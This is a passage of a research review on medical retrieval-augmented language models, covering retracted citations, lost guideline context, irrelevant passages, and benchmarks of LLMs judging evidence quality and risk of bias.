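LLMs seldom mention retractions or serious concerns about an article without being asked. The Scientist's *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles* describes a test in which Mike Thelwall's team asked ChatGPT to rate the quality of 217 articles, 30 times each, from their titles and abstracts. All of the articles had been retracted or contained disputed claims. None of the 6,510 replies mentioned a retraction or a serious concern, and most of the articles got high ratings.

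Asking a model whether an article has been retracted helps little when the model can't look anything up. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) asked three offline LLMs about 161 prominent retracted articles, and they said the article had not been retracted in 82% to 88% of cases. When given the titles and abstracts of 34,070 sound articles, the models falsely claimed a retraction only 28 times. If an offline model says a paper was retracted, a doctor should look into it, but a "no" is almost no evidence that the paper hasn't been retracted.

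Widely used chatbots and research tools also have trouble with retracted articles. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested the free versions of nine tools on 15 retracted articles, 13 of them medical. For each article, they asked for an overview of the topic, relevant papers and a summary of the article, then asked whether a journal had retracted it and why.

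| Tool | Articles with all five answers correct | Articles that appeared in overviews without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |

The three tools at the bottom are made for researchers. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that such products may rely on their own databases, which don't update when a journal retracts a paper. In a separate test, OpenEvidence did well on the overviews but was fully correct for only 2 of 13 articles. It therefore seems better at leaving out retracted papers than at identifying one when a user asks about it. The tests ran from June to September 2025, and current versions may do better.

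Of 93 retracted articles about stem cells, three chatbots (Grok, DeepSeek and ChatGPT-4o) drew on 84 in their answers, according to *Dead Science Walking* (2026). A news report in the AI Incident Database describes a much lower rate for medical imaging. When researchers asked GPT-4o questions based on 21 retracted papers, its answers referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in three. The two studies used different kinds of question, so their figures don't give a general rate.

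*Dead Science Walking* proposes a score for testing AI systems that write or search for research:

Rₐ = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning) / (all citations that support a claim)

The score divides by the number of supporting citations, or by 1 if there are none. An answer that cites ten papers, one of them retracted, scores 0.9 even if the retracted paper is the only one on the dose, and a doctor could then give the wrong dose. For medical answers, it would be safer to count it as a failure whenever a treatment recommendation relies on a retracted paper and the answer doesn't flag the retraction.

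Retraction doesn't always mean the conclusion was wrong. One of the 15 articles was a large trial of the Mediterranean diet and heart disease. The *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted it in 2018 because the researchers hadn't properly randomised some participants, then published a new analysis with similar conclusions. Evidence grading could have caught that problem, since faulty randomisation is a standard reason to lower a rating.

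Grading is much worse at catching fraud, because a dishonest researcher can describe excellent methods. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a test of 21 chatbots on a list of 132 publications, including the 50 most cited retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, a German anaesthetist. The chatbots did not reliably identify the retracted papers and gave different answers to the same prompt. Boldt had published trials of starch solutions, which doctors gave to patients who had lost blood or fluid. When reviewers left those trials out of a pooled analysis, starch was associated with more deaths.

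The right way to check for retracted papers is to look them up. Crossref, which registers identifiers for research papers, publishes a list of retractions, and PubMed carries retraction notices. Labenbacher and colleagues recommend that developers check citations against such sources in real time. A corpus of guidelines and labels contains few papers to look up, but a guideline may recommend a treatment based on a trial whose paper a journal later retracted. To find such cases, the software would also have to check the guideline's reference list.

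### A treatment for the wrong condition

Software can also distort a good document. To explain why they built a hypergraph, Dou and colleagues use a source text that describes catheter ablation as one of the most effective treatments for intra-atrial reentrant tachycardia, particularly in patients who respond poorly to drugs or can't tolerate them. In this rhythm disorder, an electrical signal circles within the heart's upper chambers. During an ablation, a doctor threads a thin tube into the heart and destroys the tissue that carries the signal.

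In one example, an LLM building a conventional knowledge graph shortens "intra-atrial reentrant tachycardia" to "tachycardia", which means any fast heartbeat. The graph then lists ablation as the most effective treatment for tachycardia. Fever, dehydration and blood loss all cause tachycardia, and patients with these problems need treatment for the cause. Ablation would expose them to the risks of a heart procedure for no benefit.

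Dou and colleagues' corrected link names the right disorder, but it calls ablation the "most effective treatment method", while the source text calls it one of the most effective. The link also omits the source's point about drugs. A doctor who relied on it might refer a patient for ablation before trying a tablet.

Grading the evidence would not have caught this error and might have made it worse. If good trials supported ablation for the rare disorder, the software could have attached their high grade to the false statement about tachycardia. Catching the error requires a person or a second LLM to compare each extract with its source. Dou and colleagues' system would allow this because it stores each piece of evidence with the text it came from, but it has no field for the document's date.

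### What a passage leaves behind

Ordinary passage search avoids this kind of rewriting because it gives the LLM the original words. But guideline authors write for readers who have the whole document, so they often put essential information several pages from the recommendation. Suppose page 14 of the obstetricians' guideline contains the sentence "Offer corvadine 10 mg three times a day."

| What the doctor needs to know | Where the guideline has it | What the LLM may do without it |
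|---|---|---|
| The recommendation is conditional, with very low certainty evidence | A summary table on page 3 | Present it as firm advice |
| It applies to women in hospital with severe vomiting | The section heading on page 12 | Recommend the drug for mild morning sickness |
| Doctors should not combine it with certain heart drugs | A footnote on page 15 | Miss a dangerous interaction |
| A newer version came out in 2026 | The publisher's website | Present old advice as current |

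The sentence on page 14 is an accurate copy of the guideline. An answer that repeated it would pass a faithfulness check, since the passage fully supports the answer.

The panel has already graded the evidence in this example, so grading it again would waste time. When the software splits the document into passages, it needs to copy the grade, section heading and date into each passage's record. Footnotes are harder to handle because the software has to work out which sentence each one belongs to. Handling old versions requires version control, a record of which document replaces which.

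Converting a guideline to plain text damages flowcharts even more than prose. In *Using Clinical Guidelines, domain ontology, and LLMs for Personalized Leukemia Treatment Recommendations*, Xu, Dumontier and Sun used a National Comprehensive Cancer Network guideline on acute lymphoblastic leukaemia, whose advice depends on a series of if-then decisions about the patient's age, type of leukaemia and response to treatment. The arrows between those decisions disappear in plain text. The researchers gave GPT-4 the guideline in several forms and scored the model's advice from 0 to 1.

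| What GPT-4 received | Adherence to the guideline | Completeness of treatment |
|---|---|---|
| No guideline | 0.475 | 0.462 |
| Plain text | 0.549 | 0.541 |
| Text with tables and diagrams preserved, plus instructions to reason in steps | 0.631 | 0.628 |
| A graph of the decisions | 0.662 | 0.685 |

Plain text improved adherence only about 40% as much as Xu and colleagues' graph did. By contrast, the conventional graph in Dou and colleagues' tests lowered average scores. A likely reason for the difference is that Xu and colleagues stored the conditions on the links and checked their graph by hand.

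The experiment is small and probably makes the graph look better than it is. The researchers invented its 20 patients by following paths through that same graph. The adherence score also checks for key terms and gives half credit for a treatment that shouldn't be there, so recommending an unnecessary transplant would lose fewer points than leaving out a necessary one.

### Irrelevant passages

Even an intact passage from a sound document can do harm if it doesn't answer the question. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, by Kim, Sohn and colleagues, provides the most detailed evidence. Eighteen medical experts made 80,482 annotations on 200 questions, half from patients and half in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4o and a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, answered each question with and without retrieved documents.

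For each question, the researchers started from a list of facts that a good answer must contain. Experts counted a passage as relevant if it at least partly supported one of those facts. Only 21.8% of the top 16 passages were relevant, or about three or four per question. For 31% of the questions, none were. Together, the 16 passages covered only 40.7% of the necessary facts.

With documents, the share of answers that contained no factual errors fell from 68.0% to 62.0% for GPT-4o and from 39.5% to 38.5% for Llama. GPT-4o's six-point drop is 12 answers out of 200, and the experts agreed only moderately on what was factual, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. The share of individual statements that were correct fell by less than two points for both models.

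GPT-4o's answer to a patient's question about ibuprofen gave 400 mg as the safest single dose. It cited a study of how the body handles the drug, which had used 400 mg but hadn't examined its safety. Llama's answer to a question about whether poison ivy is contagious included material about Poison Ivy, the comic-book character.

The models also left things out. Of the necessary facts that the search missed, Llama covered 46.7% when it answered without documents and 39.4% when it answered with them. It seems to have dropped correct information that it could supply from its training. A doctor would find these omissions hard to notice, because an answer with a missing warning can still read well.

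A grade attached to each document would not have prevented these errors. The ibuprofen study may have been excellent research on absorption. A full GRADE assessment starts from the question, so a rater would have marked the study as indirect evidence on safety. A stored label such as "randomised trial" doesn't show whether a study fits the question, so the system needs a relevance filter.

Kim and colleagues built one by training a model on the experts' judgements, and combined it with a step that rewrites the question before the search. They tested the combination on new questions from five medical exams and on published clinical cases from *JAMA*. The figures are percentage-point changes in accuracy compared with the same model without documents.

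| Model | Exams, ordinary RAG | Exams, with filter and rewriting | *JAMA* cases, ordinary RAG | *JAMA* cases, with filter and rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +2.1 | +6.6 | −0.3 | +5.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.7 | +2.6 | −0.7 | +3.5 |
| GPT-4o | +0.2 | +0.5 | −2.2 | +2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.6 | −1.0 | −5.0 | −1.0 |

Filtering and rewriting both contributed to the gains over ordinary RAG, which appeared in every model, but GPT-5.4 still did slightly better with no documents. The strongest models probably know most of what these tests cover, so the passages add little and can still mislead. Documents should matter more for questions about a drug label that changed last week, but the tests didn't cover such cases.

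Even after filtering, 36.3% of the passages that Llama-3.1-8B cited in a sample of the *JAMA* cases were irrelevant. Rewriting can also misdirect the search. In one child's case, the model first guessed a parvovirus infection and searched for that, so it never found the evidence for the correct diagnosis, ehrlichiosis, a tick-borne infection.

These results don't transfer directly to a system that holds only guidelines and labels. Guidelines supplied about 723,000 of the roughly 55 million items in the corpus, and more than half of the items came from Wikipedia. A narrower corpus contains fewer irrelevant entries, such as those about comic-book characters. But accuracy on the *JAMA* cases fell when the researchers searched only medical reference works, as it did with Wikipedia alone, so using reputable documents didn't make up for missing ones.

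### Accurate answers that mislead

An LLM's answer may leave out how strong the evidence behind each source is. For example, it could truthfully tell a doctor that guidelines recommend the rotavirus vaccine for babies, and that they recommend plasma for a patient on warfarin who is bleeding inside the skull. Large trials support the vaccine, while the evidence for plasma is weak, but the doctor couldn't tell this from the word "recommend".

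GRADE's suggested wording separates "improves" from "may improve", and a medical AI system could keep that distinction if it carried the evidence grade through to its answer.

Wong, Ali and colleagues (2025) argue in *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators* that an answer can stay close to its sources, line by line, and still mislead a patient. They sent 178 health queries to Perplexity and to Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results.

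Some queries concerned 13 diagnoses that many doctors dispute. When the researchers entered only the name of the condition, Google and Perplexity always mentioned the dispute. When they asked for its symptoms, Google mentioned the dispute in 56% of cases and Perplexity in 69%. The remaining answers listed only symptoms, so a patient could easily conclude that the diagnosis was well established.

Other queries asked why an operation was safe, or why the same operation was dangerous. To compare the sources behind the two answers, the researchers used Jaccard similarity, the number of web pages that both answers cite divided by the number that either cites:

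J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The average overlap was 0.16 for Google and 0.31 for Perplexity. If each answer cited ten pages, two answers would share about three pages on Google and five on Perplexity. A worried patient and a confident one would therefore get largely different evidence about the same operation, in line with what each already believed.

Answers about complications rarely included the numbers a patient would need. Google gave complication rates for 4% of these queries, and Perplexity for 5%. Google mentioned the operation's benefits for 6%, and Perplexity for 10%. A list of ten possible complications is alarming without the information that each affects one patient in a thousand.

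Some answers also left out conditions given in their sources. When the researchers asked whether to get a double mastectomy for cancer, one answer was that many patients choose it for personal reasons, such as wanting to keep the cancer from coming back. According to the source, removing both breasts prevents no more cancer than smaller operations do, except in high-risk patients with certain genetic mutations. The answer may be literally true, but it could lead a patient to choose major surgery for a benefit she won't get.

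The services also cited sources without explaining who was behind them. When asked about the dangers of transgender medical treatment for teenagers, one cited the American College of Pediatricians, which Wong and colleagues describe as a socially conservative advocacy group. Its name is easy to confuse with that of the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional society. A list of approved publishers would prevent that mistake, but it wouldn't restore the condition missing from the mastectomy answer.

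Evidence grades would have fixed only part of what Wong and colleagues found. GRADE rates how certain an estimated effect is, not whether a disease exists. When patients asked about the operations, the system needed to retrieve both the benefits and the rates of harm, whatever the question. GRADE's summary tables often contain both, so retrieving the whole table would help more than adding a "moderate" certainty rating to a list of complications.

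The researchers wrote the queries to bring out these problems, so the percentages don't show how often ordinary searches mislead people. GPT-4o did most of the scoring, and the team spot-checked it. Both services have changed since the study. The researchers didn't ask patients what they understood from the answers, which would be the most direct test of whether an answer misleads.

### Harm to patients

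Bad research has harmed patients even without AI. The retracted articles in Labenbacher and colleagues' test included Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper linking the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism. Vaccination fell after the paper attracted wide publicity, and measles returned to places that had nearly eliminated it. *The Lancet* took 12 years to retract the paper.

Studies of AI systems that skip quality control have so far tested the systems' answers. None of the studies of bixonimania, retracted papers, lost conditions or irrelevant passages followed patients to see whether a bad answer changed their treatment or injured them. Labenbacher and colleagues warn that AI tools may contribute indirectly to patient harm by spreading retracted evidence, which is a reasonable inference, but they didn't measure such harm.

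Kim and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on the records of real dermatology patients. In a sample of 40 cases, the model missed a severe or urgent diagnosis in six, whether it used no documents, ordinary RAG or the improved version. Doctors had already seen these patients, so the model's answers couldn't affect their care.

Broader warnings also describe what chatbots said, not what people did with the answers. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* describes a February 2025 audit that graded answers from five chatbots. According to *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*, the patient safety organisation ECRI has reported that chatbots suggested wrong diagnoses and invented body parts. Such answers are dangerous, but a doctor or patient may notice the mistake before acting on it.

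The lack of recorded injuries is weak evidence of safety. If a doctor gives the wrong dose after reading an AI answer, the patient's record will show the dose but probably not the passage that led to it. Hospitals could save each answer with the passages used to produce it. They could then randomly assign some wards to a system that checks each source's retraction status, version and relevance, and compare the number of prescribing errors with the number on other wards.

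## Whether language models can judge evidence quality

If an LLM could judge the quality of studies by reading them, builders wouldn't need to store grades or limit the corpus to guidelines and labels. The model would detect that the report on forty women who took corvadine had no comparison group and give the doctor a suitably cautious answer.

To judge evidence quality, a model has to identify weak evidence, rate how weak it is on a scale the doctor understands, and adjust its conclusion to match. A model may do some of these without the others. It could mention the missing comparison group in its reasoning and still call corvadine safe in its answer. It could also label every answer "very low certainty" without identifying any weakness in the evidence. Models improve quickly, so results from a spring 2025 test may not reflect the best models of late 2026.

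### Reaching the conclusions of Cochrane reviews

MedEvidence, a benchmark that Polzak and colleagues released in May 2025, tests whether models draw the right conclusion from a set of studies. Three annotators with graduate training turned 284 conclusions from 100 Cochrane reviews into questions about whether an outcome is higher or lower with one treatment than with another. The model receives the studies that the reviewers used, as full text where that is free and as abstracts otherwise, and chooses one of five answers: higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect or insufficient data.

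The best of the 24 models, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers' answer 62.4% of the time, and GPT-4.1 matched it 60.4%. Models designed to reason at length did not consistently do better, and extra training on medical text usually lowered the score. Models were more accurate when the reviewers had given the evidence a higher GRADE certainty rating. All the models did badly when the right answer was "uncertain effect", which they rarely chose and often confused with "no difference".

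Confusing "no difference" with "uncertain" can mislead a doctor, because "no difference" means that research has more or less settled the question, while "uncertain" means that it hasn't. Every model wrongly answered a question about a trial in schools during the COVID-19 pandemic, which compared daily testing with ten days of isolation for pupils' and staff members' contacts. The Cochrane reviewers called the effect on infections uncertain because the confidence interval was wide and many staff test results were missing. DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference". It cited a rate ratio of 0.96 with an interval from 0.75 to 1.22, which allows for anything from a quarter fewer infections to a fifth more. That figure also covered only infections with symptoms, while the question was about all infections. The model had the full text of the trial but didn't mention the missing results.

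Every model got another question wrong, but DeepSeek V3's answer may have been more careful than the benchmark's. Two trials had tested whether draining the wound after pelvic surgery prevents pockets of fluid, and DeepSeek V3 called the effect uncertain because their results conflicted. The reviewers had pooled the trials and found no significant difference. Under the benchmark's rules this counts as "no difference", although a non-significant result may only mean that the trials had too few patients.

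The rules also count "reduces" and "may reduce" as the same answer, so a model gets no credit for conveying low certainty. The annotators discarded conclusions in which reviewers found a difference but were very uncertain about it. The 62.4% score therefore only roughly measures how well a model handles weak evidence.

The most striking result also needs caution. DeepSeek V3 scored 92.5% when all the studies behind a question agreed with the review's conclusion and 41.2% when none did, which Polzak and colleagues take as a sign that models struggle to be sceptical of what they read. But they measured agreement by asking DeepSeek V3 to answer from each study alone. The bottom group therefore contained only questions the model had already got wrong from every study, so a low score there is expected. The link between scores and GRADE certainty is better evidence, because human reviewers assigned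 those ratings. Even that link exists partly because the models seldom answer "uncertain", which the reviewers answered mostly when certainty was low.

### A prompt that asks for grading

The models might have been able to judge evidence but had not been asked to, so Polzak and colleagues tried a second prompt. It told each model to act as a Cochrane reviewer, summarise every study's design and population, and assign each study a level from a table that ranked evidence from systematic reviews of randomised trials down to expert opinion. The model then answered the question from its own summaries.

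The five weakest models improved, but several of the best got worse, and DeepSeek V3's accuracy fell by nearly 20%. Accuracy still depended on how certain the evidence was.

The table may have been the wrong tool because it sorts studies mainly by design. Cochrane reviews of treatments mostly pool randomised trials, so a trial with many missing results could easily get the same level as a sound one. Important details may also be lost when a model answers from summaries. A prompt built on GRADE's reasons for lowering a rating would be a fairer test.

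The stronger models usually did better with full text than with abstracts alone, and DeepSeek R1 gained 4.8 percentage points. Abstracts often leave out how many patients dropped out or how staff concealed the next patient's group assignment. Copyright restricts many medical AI systems to abstracts, so a model might miss flaws that it could spot in the full text.

### Asking a model to state a grade

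Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, tested 22 open-weight models in June 2026. The models have between 0.6 billion and 70 billion parameters, which anyone can download and inspect. The tests used 45,134 short clinical claims from public sources, of which 20,611 had a grade that could be converted to high, moderate, low or very low.

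Each model read a claim and was asked to grade the evidence for it. Tayebi Arasteh also recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing the text, and trained a simple statistical estimator to predict the grade from them. The typical model's stated grade was right 22.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among the four grades, and giving it eight worked examples made no real difference. The estimator was right 47.1% of the time. Tayebi Arasteh concludes that the models contain information about the strength of evidence that they don't express in their answers.

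The gap exaggerates the estimator's advantage, because the estimator had learned from thousands of graded claims how common each grade was, and the models had no way to know this. Of the 3,093 graded claims in the test, 1,501 were "low", so a program that answered "low" every time would score 48.5% and beat the estimator. A fairer comparison is whether higher grades went to better supported claims. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match, the estimator's grades were weakly informative, at 0.34, and the models' stated grades were close to worthless, at −0.03.

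Tayebi Arasteh then examined what the estimator was detecting. The AUROC scores below measure how well a method separates claims of one grade from the rest. A score of 50 is no better than chance, and 100 is perfect.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Counting words and letter sequences in the claim, with no LLM | 78.9 |
| Estimator reading the model's activations | 71.8 |
| Estimator, using claims from one source only | 59.9 |
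| Estimator, tested on clinical topics it had not trained on | 58.0 |
| Estimator, tested on a grading framework it had not trained on | 52.0 |

Simple word counts predicted the grade better than the activations did, and adding the activations to the word counts made the predictions worse. The signal is therefore mostly vocabulary. An estimator can learn that certain phrases are common in claims from a source whose grades tend to be low, without capturing anything about the evidence. This would explain why the estimator did hardly better than chance on an unfamiliar framework. The smallest model also gave the best results, which would be odd if the estimator were detecting medical judgement.

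A weakness of the study is that, for most claims, the grade treated as correct was based on another program's assessment of a single trial. About 96% of the grades come from Trialstreamer, an automatically maintained database of trial reports. Software had scored each trial's risk of bias, and Tayebi Arasteh converted the trial's rank on that score into a grade of moderate, low or very low.

Converting other schemes to this scale caused a different problem, because a D grade from the US Preventive Services Task Force became "very low". The strong trial evidence against beta carotene would therefore count as very weak. Only 122 claims came from the task force, but its scheme was one of the three frameworks in the transfer test, so mismatched scales may account for some of the failure.

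More importantly, the models saw only the claim. A specialist who read "The drug reduced pain at six weeks" and nothing else couldn't grade it either. The study is good evidence that these models can't grade a bare sentence, but it doesn't test whether they can grade a trial report. The result is still useful to builders of knowledge graphs, because a link such as (corvadine, treats, nausea) gives no more detail than a bare sentence. An LLM asked to add the missing grade afterwards would have almost no information to base it on.

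### Trials of mustard gas

Some evidence should make any reader suspicious. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) took 203 MedEvidence questions with a clear answer and replaced the treatment in both the question and the trial reports with something else. They kept everything else in the reports the same, including the numbers. Removing three failed replacements left 809 altered questions of four kinds.

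| Replacement | Example | A sensible response to the altered trials |
|---|---|---|
| A made-up word | Blirbex | Use them, since this could be a new drug |
| A real treatment for something else | Penicillin | Ask why anyone tested it for this condition |
| An everyday object | Bowling ball | Reject them |
| A poison or illicit drug | Mustard gas | Reject them and warn the reader |

The nine models included GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several open-weight models. They could answer "higher", "lower", "no difference" or "uncertain". Without the trial reports, they chose "uncertain" more often for the altered treatments than for the real ones. With the reports, they mostly gave the same answer as for the original treatment, whatever had replaced it.

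Mo and colleagues also told the models to be sceptical, question whether claims were plausible, and lean towards "uncertain" if the evidence looked weak. Even then, altering the treatment raised the average share of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points in every model. Asking the models to act as an experienced clinician and Cochrane reviewer made no difference.

The models' written reasoning helps distinguish failing to notice a problem from noticing it but not acting on it. When the trials were about poisons, up to 80% of the responses gave no sign that the model had noticed anything wrong. In other responses, the model noticed something odd and explained it away, in one case by taking a SIM card to be a flat, possibly absorbable material. In a few, the model reasoned as a careful reader would, such as by pointing out that cocaine would not be part of HIV treatment and questioning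 whether the article was reliable.

Mo and colleagues tested two remedies on two small models. In one, a second LLM flagged implausible or dangerous evidence. In the other, the model first answered without the trials, then received that answer alongside them. With both remedies, the models' answers mentioned the problem more often and the models' uncertainty rose slightly, but their conclusions still tended to follow the evidence.

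However, following the documents is often the right behaviour. Corvadine is a made-up name, but a real drug released after a model's training ended would be just as unfamiliar to it. Rejecting trials of unfamiliar treatments would defeat the purpose of retrieval. The questions also asked what the outcome was "given these studies", so a model that answers "higher" may be correctly reporting what a false paper contains.

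The experiment also doesn't test whether models can judge the quality of research. The altered trials kept their original designs and results, so someone rating them for risk of bias or imprecision would find little new to object to. The fabricated trial of bixonimania has a similar problem. A doctor would also notice mustard gas at once. The replacements with real treatments are more worrying, because a busy doctor could miss that a familiar drug doesn't treat the condition in question.

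### Filling in a risk-of-bias form

Models might judge evidence better with a detailed form than with a general instruction to be sceptical. Researchers have tested this mostly with Cochrane's tools for judging bias in randomised trials. The older tool, RoB 1, asks for a direct judgement on each type of bias. Its replacement, RoB 2, first asks factual questions, such as whether patients knew which treatment they were getting, and bases the judgement on the answers.

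Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials*, gave four LLMs the full text of 200 trials between March and May 2025. They compared the models' judgements with published human ones, using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is how often two raters agree and pₑ is how often they would agree by chance. Perfect agreement gives a κ of 1. If two raters agree on 60% of trials but would agree on 55% by chance, κ is only 0.11.

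| Model | Agreement with humans, RoB 1 | Agreement with humans, RoB 2 | Agreement with itself on a repeat, RoB 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT o3 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.48 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| Grok 3 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.52 |

The RoB 2 figures are barely better than chance. Nyrhi and colleagues note that agreement between trained human reviewers on this tool is typically only 0.15 to 0.20, so the models did slightly worse than humans, whose agreement is already very low.

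Their mistakes were mostly the opposite of those in MedEvidence. The models tended to find more problems than the human raters had, and only 38% of the trials that ChatGPT o3 rated high risk had the same rating from humans. One cause was that the models failed to look up trial protocols, even when they had correctly identified the registration number. Without a protocol, a rater can't tell whether investigators changed their outcomes after seeing the results. But overall agreement hardly improved when Nyrhi and colleagues used the human ratings for that item, so most of the disagreement came from the models' strictness on other items.

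Models seem to look for flaws when a form prompts them to, but when asked about a treatment they may overlook flaws they might otherwise have found. DeepSeek V3 was tested in both studies and was too trusting in one and too harsh in the other. If its judgement depends this much on the wording of the task, a builder can't assume that a model that criticises a trial on request will also discount it when answering a doctor.

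Agreement with human raters is an imperfect measure of a model's accuracy, because the humans may be wrong. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, three experienced reviewers applied RoB 2 to 46 trials from Cochrane reviews, and their consensus differed significantly from Cochrane's judgements. *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias* reports that ChatGPT-4o agreed with human reviewers on overall risk more often than some pairs of humans agree with each other, but clearly less often than the best pairs, who agree about 80% of the time. It did about as well as a human at judging whether investigators had randomised patients properly.

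LLMs' accuracy depends heavily on which risk-of-bias tool they use. *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* describes earlier work in which LLMs were more than 85% accurate with a simplified version of the older tool, which depends on finding explicit statements in the text. With RoB 2, accuracy on some types of bias was as low as 57%. Models seem to do better when the text states the answer explicitly than when they have to infer it from several sentences.

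A checklist can also measure how completely a study is reported rather than how strong its evidence is. *Agreement Between Large Language Models, Human Reviewers, and Authors* (2026) tested ChatGPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on STROBE, a list of items that reports of observational studies should include. The models and senior experts tended to be stricter than junior reviewers, who were more willing to accept the authors' own statements. That is encouraging, but STROBE covers only what a paper reports, so a paper on the forty women could score well by stating plainly that it had no comparison group.

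### Newer models and the rules of the form

Huang, Tang and colleagues tested more recent models, including Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (September 2026). Their test used RoB 2, which has 22 factual questions in five groups called domains. Fixed rules turn the answers in each domain into a proposed judgement of low risk, some concerns or high risk, and the worst domain largely determines the overall judgement.

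Huang and colleagues checked whether each model followed these rules by comparing its judgement for each domain with the one that the rules produce from the model's own answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best.

| Domain | Gemini 3.1 Pro's judgement matched the rules |
|---|---|
| Randomisation | 95.1% |
| Departures from the assigned treatment | 58.5% |
| Missing results | 87.9% |
| Measurement of the outcome | 97.5% |
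| Selective reporting | 99.1% |

It followed the rules at every step in only 45.1% of assessments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 managed 29.9% and GPT-5.1 managed 23.8%. Huang and colleagues describe this as a catastrophic compounding of errors, but one domain causes most of it. If mistakes in the five domains were independent, the chance of getting all of them right would be:

0.951 × 0.585 × 0.879 × 0.975 × 0.991 ≈ 0.47

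This is very close to the 46.75% that Huang and colleagues observed. Without the second domain, the product would be 0.81.

The problem is also easy to remedy because the rules are fixed, so the LLM can answer the factual questions and ordinary software can work out the judgement. When Huang and colleagues enforced the rules this way, accuracy improved by 2% to 24%, depending on the model. Some of the mismatches may not be errors, since the tool's rules only produce a suggested judgement and human raters can depart from it.

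A model can follow the rules and still assess a trial incorrectly. If it misread the trial, it could answer every question wrongly and reach a judgement consistent with those answers. In a separate test with the older tool, Huang and colleagues compared the text each model quoted to support its judgement with the text human experts had chosen. Even when Gemini 3.1 Pro quoted nearly the same text as the experts, it gave the wrong judgement 18.6% of the time.

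They also report many "blind guesses", in which a model reached the right judgement but quoted different text. The label is too harsh, because the test required a very close match. When they loosened this requirement as far as possible, the share of blind guesses for Gemini 3 Flash fell from 46.5% to 3.1%. In many of these cases, the model had probably quoted part of the right passage, or another passage that supported the same point.

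### Appraising a whole paper

*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (August 2026) reports the most favourable result. The study used 24 papers on whether a virus related to one that causes breast tumours in mice causes breast cancer in humans. The evidence on this question conflicts, which makes it a good test. For each paper, three experts answered a long questionnaire about the paper's reliability, the strength of its evidence and how far it met criteria for showing that a microbe causes cancer. Four LLMs answered the same questions in November 2025.

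GPT-5 and the much smaller GPT-5 Nano were statistically indistinguishable from the experts. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash did similarly well on most tasks but too often judged that a paper had met the criteria for causation. Invented statements were rare.

The comparison made it fairly easy for a model to pass. The researchers measured how well three experts agreed with each other, then added the model as a fourth rater and measured agreement again. Only three of the six pairs among four raters include the model, so on multiple-choice questions its disagreements had half the effect they would have in a direct comparison. With only 24 papers, the comparison could also miss a modest difference.

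The models' remaining weaknesses were in appraising methods and spotting contradictions within a paper. A reader would need these skills to notice that the exposed group in the bixonimania "trial" already had pinker eyelids before the trial began. The researchers couldn't directly compare the models' error rates on these tasks with the experts', so humans may have missed some of the same problems.

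### From one trial to a GRADE rating

A GRADE rating covers all the evidence on an outcome, so assessing every trial perfectly would give a model only part of the rating. Some of the rest is easy to automate. Once a person has chosen the smallest benefit that matters, a few lines of code can check whether a confidence interval crosses it. Publication bias is much harder, because even a careful reading of the journals would not have revealed the 22 unfavourable antidepressant trials missing from them.

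Unlike a stored grade, an LLM can check whether the trials included patients like the one the doctor is asking about.

Misjudging single trials can also change a whole rating, and judging them too harshly can do harm, as can judging them too leniently. Suppose five trials of equal weight show that corvadine relieves vomiting, and human raters consider two of them at high risk of bias. Those two carry 40% of the weight, which is normally too little for raters using Core GRADE to lower the certainty. If an LLM wrongly flags two more, the share rises to 80% and the rating drops a level. The doctor then reads that corvadine "likely improves" vomiting when the evidence supports "improves".

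Published tests give builders no good reason to replace a guideline's printed grade with an LLM's opinion. An LLM is more useful when nobody has graded the evidence. It could answer the factual questions on a form and quote the text behind each answer, software could apply the grading rules, and a person could check the quotations. Because this would not be instant, it suits a corpus prepared in advance better than a question from a waiting doctor.

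The best test of whether a model can do without stored grades would change only the quality of the evidence. MedEvidence compares different questions with one another, and Mo and colleagues changed the treatment but not the quality of the trials. A researcher could instead write two versions of the corvadine report that state the same conclusion in the same words. One would describe forty women with no comparison group, and the other would describe forty thousand women with a suitable comparison group. A model that can judge evidence should call the drug's safety very uncertain after reading the first and be noticeably more confident after reading the second. The experiment would cost little to run on each new model, and it would measure the change in the answer the doctor receives.

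## Retrieval systems that use evidence grades

LLMs don't yet grade evidence reliably enough to do it while a doctor waits, so some builders attach a grade to each document in advance. The software can then use the grade in four main ways, and a system can combine them.

| Design | What the software does | What a doctor asking about corvadine may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | Drops every passage below a chosen grade | All the evidence on birth defects, if none of it is better than low certainty |
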